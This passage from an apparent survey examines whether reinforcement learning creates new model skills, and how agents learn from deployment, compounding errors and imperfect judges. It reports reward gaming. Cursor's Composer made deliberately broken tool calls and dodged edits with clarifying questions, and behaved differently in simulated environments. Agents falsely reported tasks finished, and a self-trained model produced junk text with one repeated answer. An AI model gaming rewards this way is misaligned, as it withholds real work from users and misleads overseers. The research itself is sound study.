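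The model probably wrote some correct programs during the plateau. Each training step used 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. If only 0.1% of them were correct, the model would have had fewer than one success per step to learn from on average, but about 350 over the whole plateau. Each success makes further ones slightly more likely, so progress can be almost invisible for a long time and then very fast.

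The judge gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. With 20 test cases, for example, a score has 21 possible values and can carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with one bit for a pass-or-fail verdict. Partial credit let the model learn which wrong programs were closer to working.

This did not work for every family. On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and levelled off, and it never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model on easier families instead of giving partial credit. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number did not.

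To test how far a learned skill would transfer, researchers trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised on six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or a moving one. On unfamiliar combinations of these features, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. But it stayed near zero on qualitatively new dynamics, such as special starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. The model could combine simulation code it already knew how to write, but the new dynamics needed an idea that the training scenes had not required. *OMEGA* (2025) reported the same result for mathematics problems that called for a new kind of strategy, with accuracy staying near zero in most settings.

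### Varying the number of tool-use rounds

An agent that uses tools can fail because it had too few attempts, or because each attempt was too short. Finding the nationality of a film's director, for example, may take one search for the director and another for the nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of interaction. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, with successes counted separately for each T.

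The experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search a collection of ten paragraphs for each question. One version trained with GRPO on 200 questions and received a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate a scripted expert on the same questions. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each search question allowed up to five rounds.

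| 100 problems of each type | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step search questions | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |

On the two-step questions, the model gained five problems and lost one after reinforcement learning. The base model was slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it as k grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

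Gaining five problems and losing one is a small difference. If training had no effect and each of the six changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, which were meant as a control, reinforcement learning gained three and lost three. The imitation model solved five more mathematics problems than the base model, although it had not trained on mathematics. That gain is larger than the four-problem increase that Zhai and colleagues present as expansion.

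Other results in the paper vary by similar amounts. The reinforcement-trained model solved 80 two-step questions with two rounds of search, 78 with three and 81 with five. Extra rounds should not make questions unsolvable, so the drop from 80 to 78 is probably noise. A checkpoint saved 150 steps before training ended solved 78 with five rounds.

Problems that a model solves very rarely can produce this much variation. If its true success rate on a problem is 1%, it has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Two such tests of the same model would give different results about half the time, so across twelve such problems, the results would differ on about six.

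The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. On the two-step questions, nine problems were solvable only by the reinforcement-trained model and one only by the imitation model, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A plausible reason is that the imitation model repeated the same searches more often, so it gained less from extra attempts. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried only 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with about 40 for the base model and 46 for the reinforcement-trained model. But the main comparison used one training run per method, so another pair of runs might give a different gap.

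Varying T did show that interaction mattered. The base model solved three of the two-step questions without searching, 67 with one search and 76 with two. But because it solved 67 with only one search, many of the questions probably did not require two steps. The model may have known part of the answer already or guessed it in one of its 64 attempts.

Zhai and colleagues argue that training shifted probability towards useful strategies that the base model already had. On the five newly solved questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but used it badly when writing the next search. That sounds more like amplification than expansion. However, they did not test whether the base model would have solved these questions in a few thousand attempts.

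### What zero successes can prove

The 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, for n attempts that all fail, comes from a short calculation. A model with a true success rate of p fails every attempt with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the exact limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
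| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A success rate of 4.6% is high enough for reinforcement learning, because a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 31% of the time. So even if the initial checkpoint failed a problem 64 times, training may quickly improve its success rate by amplifying an ability it already had.

Pooling many problems gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate. If 64 attempts at each of 150 problems all fail, that average is probably below 0.03%. One of the problems could still have a rate of several per cent if the model had no chance on the others. All these limits apply only to the prompts and sampling settings tested. A clearer prompt or more random sampling could reveal successes the original test missed.

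### Effective support and primitive skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities without knowing what the initial checkpoint can do. Qu proposes two measurements. Effective support is whether complete successes are likely enough to turn up within a feasible number of attempts, so a task may have effective support when a million attempts are feasible but not when only a thousand are. Primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each component skill when given the right intermediate state and told which operation to perform. Qu scores this by the weakest component, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

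If a model can perform every step of a task and sometimes completes the whole task, training can make it succeed more often. If it can perform every step but almost never completes the whole task, it needs help combining the steps. A model that can't perform the steps has to learn those too. If a model seems to solve the whole task but fails on the steps, the result needs checking, because the model may have memorised answers or found a shortcut, or the tests of the steps may be faulty.

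To test these ideas, Qu trained three small language models on two operations for five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, wrapping round so that 9 becomes 2. For example, F followed by G turns 41385 into 13854 and then 43854. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Some models also trained on worked compositions, which are examples of complete solutions. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions.

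The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, with the results averaged over three runs.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 worked compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 worked compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
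| F and G, then 300 worked compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models that had learned both F and G performed each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. Two of the three stayed at zero after reinforcement learning, so knowing the steps was not enough. The third, Gemma, improved to 47.6% because it had already solved a few training prompts before reinforcement learning. According to its training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each.

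If Gemma solved each of those six prompts only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000, roughly a thousandth of the 4.6% limit. At that rate, it had a 64% chance of no successes in the 9,600 test attempts, so a result of zero was to be expected even though the model had enough support to start learning.

Gemma's final pass@64 was 50.0%, hardly higher than its pass@1, so extra attempts rarely helped. The averages do not show whether this was because each trained model had mastered some problems and not others, or because some training runs succeeded and others failed.

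Just 100 worked examples of combining the steps raised pass@1 for the other two models, from zero to 6.4% for Qwen3 and to 4.6% for Qwen2.5. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 45.2% and 31.1%. The examples provided outside information about how to combine the steps, and practice made the models much more reliable at doing so.

The results are less clear about whether measuring primitive skills is useful. Models that first learned F alone and then saw 300 worked compositions still scored almost zero when tested on G alone. But they sometimes used G correctly in a full solution, and reinforcement learning improved the models. Testing G separately had therefore failed to detect a skill they could use in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that primitive coverage helps predict the result once effective support is known.

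*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that the component skills matter. The researchers invented thousands of biographies and asked questions that required a model to combine facts it had memorised with facts given in the prompt. One model first learned to use each kind of fact separately, and reinforcement learning on combined questions then nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that had learned only one of these skills improved much less. So did models that had trained on a small number of combined questions, although they began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy to the first model.

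The model that had learned both skills kept its lead over its initial checkpoint even at k = 512. When a model had trained directly on the combined questions from the start, its initial checkpoint caught up by about k = 32. Cheng and colleagues interpret the lasting gap as evidence of a new skill. But the first model's initial checkpoint, which had both separate skills, already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly, so it had some ability to combine the skills before this training.

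### What a new skill seems to need

These results suggest that to learn a new skill through reinforcement learning, a model needs the component skills in a form it can use within the task. It also needs at least a few complete successes during training, or feedback that leads it towards them. Gemma had its six prompts and Yuan and colleagues' model had its two-function problems, while Sun and colleagues' model needed partial credit to reach its first successes. ASH, the Pokémon agent, had no battle wins and used the battle menu poorly, which is why human videos helped it so much.

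Practice also has to include combining the parts, because training on single skills may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues' model learned little about nesting functions from training on single ones. In *OMEGA*, models often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills they had practised separately, but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks can improve the single skills as well.

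Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no examples of combining them. Yuan and colleagues did this without such examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve separate algebra problems but did not improve when it practised on chains of three to five. It improved only if its earlier training had included chains of two. The difference may be that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve, while *Select and Improve* started with longer chains. If so, both results depend on effective support, meaning whether the model can already solve the practice problems some of the time, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

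Imitation also gave mixed results. Copying DeepSeek-R1 expanded what a smaller model could solve, but copying scripted searches seems to have made Zhai and colleagues' agent less capable. Training directly on Cheng and colleagues' combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but 18% on types involving relations the model had not practised. Demonstrations can teach a model a strategy it lacks or a narrow routine, depending on how varied they are and how well the strategy carries over to new problems.

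The clearest cases of expansion come from artificial tasks and models with at most eight billion parameters, while the evidence for amplification includes ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks and models with up to 32 billion. None of these experiments shows how often expansion happens in the much larger training runs of frontier laboratories. Averaging results over easy and hard problems can hide expansion, so Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that strong initial checkpoints never solve. They also point out that in a large mixed training set, each of these problems may come up too rarely for the model to get through the long plateau.

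## Training on trajectories from real use

Researchers who run practice experiments choose the tasks and can let a model try the same problem hundreds of times. An agent in real use works on whatever its users ask for. A programmer who wants a bug fixed usually asks once, and then the code changes. GRPO therefore has no group of attempts to compare, and nobody can estimate pass@64 from the records. Success is also harder to judge, because a user may ignore a good suggestion when interrupted, or accept a bad one and delete it a minute later.

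Several versions of the policy usually act at once, and their recordings get mixed together, because pausing every robot or session until a new policy is ready would waste much of the data. Failures can also break things or waste a customer's time, which limits how freely an agent can explore.

Most of the robot studies use tasks that researchers set. The coding assistants learn from real users, but their developers have released only a few figures.

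### A fleet of 96 robots

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) pooled recordings from up to 96 two-armed robots and trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Each policy first learned from human demonstrations and from operators who took over when a robot went wrong. After that, the operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

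The policy then learned by behavioural cloning on the fleet's successful attempts, with failures deciding which successes it trained on most. When an attempt fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end. It compares the camera images and joint positions in the clip with those in successful trajectories, and picks the ten trajectories with the most similar stretches. It extends each stretch by a second on either side and updates the priority w of every one-second block of actions in the data:

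new w = 0.88 × old w + overlap,

where the overlap is the share of the block that lies inside a chosen stretch. Training samples blocks in proportion to their priority. A new block starts at 0.5. If the next failure picks it out, its priority rises to 1.44, while the priority of a block that was not picked falls to 0.44. The policy then trains on the first block about three times as often. If robots keep fumbling the charger, training concentrates on recordings in which a robot in nearly the same position handled it correctly.

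The robots do not wait for each other. In a run of about seven hours, they made 9,834 attempts, and a typical attempt took 0.6 to 4.2 minutes, depending on the robot. Yu and colleagues calculated that the robots would have made only a third as many attempts if each update had waited for one attempt from every robot. Each robot gets its actions from whichever version of the policy the servers currently hold, and the servers receive new weights every 500 training steps. Training uses a rolling window of successful attempts, which covers roughly the last two hours by the study's figures and so includes attempts by several versions of the policy.

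Behavioural cloning can tolerate this mixture because a successful grasp is a usable demonstration whichever version produced it. The update interval may still matter. With 16 robots, the success rate for phone packing was 86.7% with 500 steps between updates, 80.0% with 1,500 and 75.0% with 100. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the difference between 86.7% and 80.0% could be due to chance.

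The table shows success rates before and after training on the fleet's experience. Yu and colleagues measured them on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
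| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Every policy started with a success rate of at least 60%, so training amplified existing skills. The practical gain was still large. The final policies succeeded more often than six people operating the robots remotely, who succeeded 75.0% of the time on phone packing.

With 16 robots, copying successes without using the failures lowered the phone-packing policy's success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%, while using failures to set the priorities raised it to 86.7%. With eight robots, even the full method left the policy below its starting level on phone packing and stool assembly. Unlike the idealised filtering update, real training on successes can lower the success rate.

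More robots generally gave better results, but Yu and colleagues kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also had more data. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a policy learns more from 96 robots than from 16 robots working six times as long. The robots also practised set tasks at one site, with staff on hand to reset them, although Yu and colleagues call this learning during deployment. The study provides good evidence about pooling experience, but little evidence about tasks that users choose or failures that have consequences for them.

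### Learning from old policies and human corrections

The fleet method never trains on the actions in failed attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used such actions in *Learning while Deploying* to train a critic, a model that estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given action. A critic can learn from actions taken by old policies, new policies or people, because it predicts what follows an action without assuming the action was good. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

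Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, mixing stored data with new attempts and human corrections. The average score was 0.76 after imitation of demonstrations, 0.88 after training on the stored data alone, and 0.95 after adding four hours of new fleet experience. The human corrections may account for some of the final 0.07 gain.

On the four long tasks, such as brewing tea, the scores are averages over individual steps, with half credit for a step that needed a retry, rather than success rates for the whole task. The final average on these tasks was 0.91. A robot with an independent 91% chance of completing each of six steps would complete all six only 57% of the time. The policy started at 0.64 or higher on every task, so it mainly became more reliable at work it could already partly do.

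### Keeping the good parts of failed trials

If a robot grasps a block correctly and then drops it, a filter that keeps only successful attempts discards the good grasp. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Robo-COP, a system designed to keep correct steps from failed attempts.

Robo-COP uses a language model to write a short program for each task. The program can give the robot policy an instruction or call scripted movements, and the system logs both as one stream of actions. After a trial, a model reads the program, its output and the feedback, cuts the log into segments and labels each with the intended skill. A second model checks frames from the video. A segment enters the training data only if both models accept it. In one failed trial, both accepted the part where the robot picked up a coffee cup. In another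 example, the first model accepted a grasp, but the video showed the gripper closing on empty air.

A policy trained on these segments may be worse than the old one, so Robo-COP tests it during normal trials, with the old policy and scripts as fallbacks. It adopts the new policy only if that policy performs its target skills and doesn't greatly reduce overall success or success on skills improved earlier. It rejected five of 12 candidates in simulation. After each decision, it also marks as unverified any old advice against using the policy. Otherwise, a note that the policy was bad at grasping could stop the system from discovering that the policy had improved.

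Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of ten simulated tasks, then tested on 50 new object arrangements per task. Robo-COP succeeded 73.8% of the time. The same system with a frozen policy reached 64.8%, and a version that trained on a fixed schedule and adopted every new policy reached 65.8%.

The gain that clearly came from training the policy is smaller than these averages suggest. Robo-COP led the frozen version by 11.3 percentage points on the six tasks where it adopted a new policy, but also by 5.5 points on the four where both systems used the original weights. The 5.5-point lead must have come from the notes in memory or from chance, which could also explain about half of the 11.3-point lead. On the three tasks that the original policy could complete by itself, Robo-COP did worse than the frozen version, at 80.0% against 89.3%.

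On real robots, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 38.3% with the frozen version to 50.0% with Robo-COP. The whole increase came from one task, in which Robo-COP succeeded in 14 of 20 tests and the frozen version in 7. If the two were equally good at that task, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

The clearest change in simulation was in handling objects, where failed grasps and drops fell from 68 to 40 in 500 trials. This looks like amplification, but the training data also included scripted movements, so the policy may have learned some motions it had never produced. Success on whole tasks can't show whether it did, because a script can finish the task when the policy fails. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can learn only skills that its policy or scripts already perform at least in part.

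In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly moved skills from one part of a system to another. At first, a language-model agent did most of each simulated task and called the robot policy only to handle objects. The researchers then retrained the policy on the system's successful runs. The agent repeated the task using only the useful steps, and the policy learned from the new recording, because simply cutting wasted movements from the original would have left sudden jumps in the robot's position.

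The retrained policy could take over earlier in each task, which cut the cost of language-model calls by 41.3% and the time by 37.5% without lowering the success rate. The policy learned to do work that the agent used to do, but the system as a whole gained no new skill.

### A robot at work in a library

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-improvement loop on a job that people needed done. For two weeks, a robot photographed shelves in the East Asia Library while a vision-language model identified the books. The robot scanned 2,103 shelves and saved staff an estimated 18.7 hours.

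The library's catalogue provided most of the supervision, but it could not label the photographs by itself because some books were checked out or stored elsewhere. The model received a list of the books that belonged in each section, and the system kept its answers only if they matched the catalogue and the books appeared in the right order. Training on the accepted answers raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32.0% to 71.8%.

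The robot's movements were programmed and did not improve, but the model got better at reading, even outside the library. Its scores on tests of reading difficult text rose from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. Much of the gain was probably amplification, because the model could already identify about a third of the books. Average accuracy doesn't show whether it also learned to read some faded or damaged labels that it would never have read before, however many attempts it had.

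### Learning from accepted code suggestions

A coding assistant has no catalogue to check against, so its developers have to infer success from what users do next. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Tab model on these reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

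0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and by making none when p is below that. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trained Tab with a policy-gradient method from the same family as REINFORCE. This kind of update needs data from the current policy, so Cursor could not mix data from old and new versions as freely as in the robot fleet. It therefore released each new checkpoint to users and collected their reactions before the next update, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours. Each reaction carries little information, but Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

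The signal is noisy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment with an open-source coding assistant, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to think about a good suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejecting it.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79, and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. This is what we would expect if the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Its suggestions may also have improved, but we can't separate the two effects from these figures, or tell whether the model learned to predict edits that it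 couldn't predict before.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but the person giving instructions is hard to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can also sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulated one to get a better reward.

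Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor turned users' responses into rewards. Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026. Each cycle collected billions of tokens from user sessions, updated the weights and tested the new checkpoint for regressions before releasing it. This took about five hours. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes from A/B tests, which give different users different versions:

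| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stayed in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Composer also learned ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

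This can happen even though training never rewards a broken call. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a genuine attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding. Its expected reward is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so other actions become more likely, including the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

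Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Asking a question is sometimes the right choice, just as Tab should sometimes make no suggestion. But Tab's reward favored making no suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was below a chosen threshold, while a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Composer would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

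Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is harder to get away with in real use because users notice when the agent isn't helping. This is partly true, but users' dissatisfaction can correct the problem only if it reaches the reward or the developers. In both examples, the reward did not reflect the problem. Some kinds of gaming might improve the reported measures. If an agent avoids difficult edits, a larger share of its edits may survive, and a user who gives up entirely sends no dissatisfied message.

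The A/B results suggest that Composer became slightly more useful for the work people gave it, but Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the baseline rates or the uncertainty. They also do not report whether the new version completed any tasks that the old one could not complete in repeated attempts. Measuring that would require saving users' projects and requests, then running both versions on each request many times from the same starting point.

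## How errors build up within a task and over rounds of training

Composer's broken tool calls became more common over many updates. An agent's mistakes can also multiply much faster, within a single attempt. One wrong action can put the agent in a situation its training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Both are examples of compounding error, in which one error makes later errors more likely, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

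### One wrong action leads to another

Suppose a policy learns to steer a racing kart by copying a person who always stays near the middle of the track. Near the middle, it steers almost as well as the person. But if a small error takes it to the edge, it gets a view that wasn't in any demonstration, so it hasn't learned to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert reaches at step t, the policy chooses a different action with probability εₜ, and ε is the average of these probabilities over the whole task. Until its first mistake, the policy is wherever the expert would have been, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. The policy may never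 get back on course, in which case each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards can cost an extra 1. The total extra cost is therefore at most

Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT².

A policy that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake. The average number of bad steps depends on whether the policy can recover from its mistakes.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Bad steps if each mistake costs one step | Bad steps if the policy never recovers |
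|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37.2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |

For the first row, the formula εT² gives an upper limit of 100 bad steps, which is uninformative because the task has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is clearer at the lower error rate, where doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

### Correcting the policy where it goes wrong

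In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat.

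To see why this helps, let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Handing over one step earlier changes only one action, and the change matters only if the policy would have got that action wrong. The difference in cost is therefore at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. Adding up these differences, from the expert doing everything to the policy doing everything, gives

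extra cost ≤ uTε.

If an expert could undo any mistake within five steps, u would be about 5, and an agent with a 1% error rate over 100 steps would lose at most about five steps. But if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the loss again grows quadratically with T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, querying the expert does no better than behavioural cloning.

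DAgger's guarantee also assumes unlimited data in each round, roughly uT rounds and a convex loss function, which neural networks generally don't have. The policy must be able to learn the corrections, because ε can't fall below the error of the best available policy on the collected situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In the kart game, more laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't improve the policy, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the policy ran into obstacles during training and learned to get past them.

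The method takes up the expert's time. Twenty rounds took about 20,000 labelled images for the kart and 100,000 for Mario, where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. An agent that trains on its own attempts reaches the relevant situations anyway, but it still needs a person or another system to correct it. Xiao and colleagues used helper policies to provide these corrections for robots. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes the same need in phone agents, because one wrong tap changes every later screen and recordings of successful attempts contain little about how to recognise a wrong screen or get back from it.

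### When errors grow more slowly or faster

The quadratic formula assumes a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead fixed the number of demonstrations and proved that, under four conditions, the policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. Training must minimise the sum of −log π, as behavioural cloning usually does. The policy must use the same weights at every step and be able to represent the expert exactly, and the expert must always choose the same action in the same situation.

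This works because summing −log π over a demonstration gives the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. Training therefore limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt. With n demonstrations, that chance is roughly proportional to 1/n, however long the task is, and a departure reduces the total reward by at most T. Longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from, which lowers the error rate per step, ε. If ε halves when the task doubles in length, εT² only doubles.

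Foster and colleagues found no sign that errors compounded in a simulated walking robot or in the Atari game BeamRider. Their policies' shortfall, as a share of the available reward, did not increase with the length of the attempt. Errors can still grow quadratically with length if the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a robot's joint. A policy that chooses among eight buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that sets an angle is nearly always slightly off. If the deviation grows by 5% at every step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that exponential growth can occur even in smooth, stable systems. The proof concerns the hardest problems of this kind, and the simulated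 walker shows that errors do not grow this way in every continuous task.

Many robot policies choose several actions at once, called a chunk, and carry them out before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that chunking reduces compounding error. Making fewer decisions does not explain the benefit, since policies that computed a new action at every step, after a delay, did about as well across 90 simulated tasks. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a policy's actions and measured whether they grew or shrank. Letting the policy observe again and choose new actions rarely made a growing error clearly shrink. Goyal concludes that training should deliberately expose policies to deviations, as Xiao and colleagues' recordings of recoveries did.

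### When the judge accepts failures

A filter that selects whole attempts can't say which action would have been better, and it also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 failures. The training set then contains 67 attempts, of which only 27% are correct. In general, the correct share is

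pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the agent's success rate, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts and b is the share of failures that it accepts. With the same judge, the correct share rises to 67% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time and 95% when it succeeds half the time.

Even the mostly wrong dataset can help. If cloning reproduced it exactly, the agent's success rate would rise from 2% to 27%. Further rounds would bring further gains if the judge were equally likely to accept any failure. But if the judge always accepts one kind of failure, such as stopping early and reporting that the task is finished, and rejects all other failures, then that failure is more likely to pass than a real success, so training favours it.

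| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate if mistakes are random | 2% | 27% | 87% | 99% |
| True success rate if one failure always passes | 2% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| Judge's acceptance rate if one failure always passes | 7% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

In the second case, the agent gets worse after the first round while the judge's figures keep improving. After ten rounds, the true success rate would be about 12%.

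Gupta and Joshi (2026) found a similar pattern in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slowed learning, whereas errors that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes caused a collapse. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Models differ in how much noise they tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

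A repeatable mistake doesn't always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests that always accepted certain wrong programs. They report that the flaw raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The model didn't produce more of the wrongly accepted programs as training went on. A flaw becomes dangerous only if the policy finds it often enough and gains enough reward from it.

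The judge's error rates can also change as the agent improves, because the remaining failures become more convincing. One judge in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, filtering would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.8 for the weak model but by only 1.08 for the strong one. The earlier calculation, in which the training set became cleaner as the agent improved, assumed that the judge's error rates did not rise.

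Larger judges may help limit the build-up of errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters learned to write programs. Its best validation score was 0.900 when real tests supplied the reward, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with a judge of four billion. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the model's true performance fell. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

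### When the model judges itself

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an outside judge. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one. This worked well at first, because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer. On two sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers. At its peak, its accuracy on separate competition problems was about double the starting level.

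On a larger and harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the correct answers kept improving it. When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the highest possible reward because all 32 answers agreed.

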